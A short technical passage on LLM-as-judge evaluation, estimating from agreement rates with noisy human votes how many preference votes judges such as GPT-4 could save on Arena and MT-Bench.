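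For preferences between chat answers, noise in human votes also limits how many votes a judge can save. If both assistants win equally often and there are no ties, a judge that agrees with single votes with probability $a$ has a correlation of $2a - 1$ with them. With 78% agreement on Arena, GPT-4-turbo would then save 31% of the votes, and with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, GPT-4 would save 49%. Even a perfect judge on MT-Bench, with the highest possible agreement of 89%, would save only 61%. The five judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, which agreed with 54% to 70% of the votes, would save between 1% and 16%.
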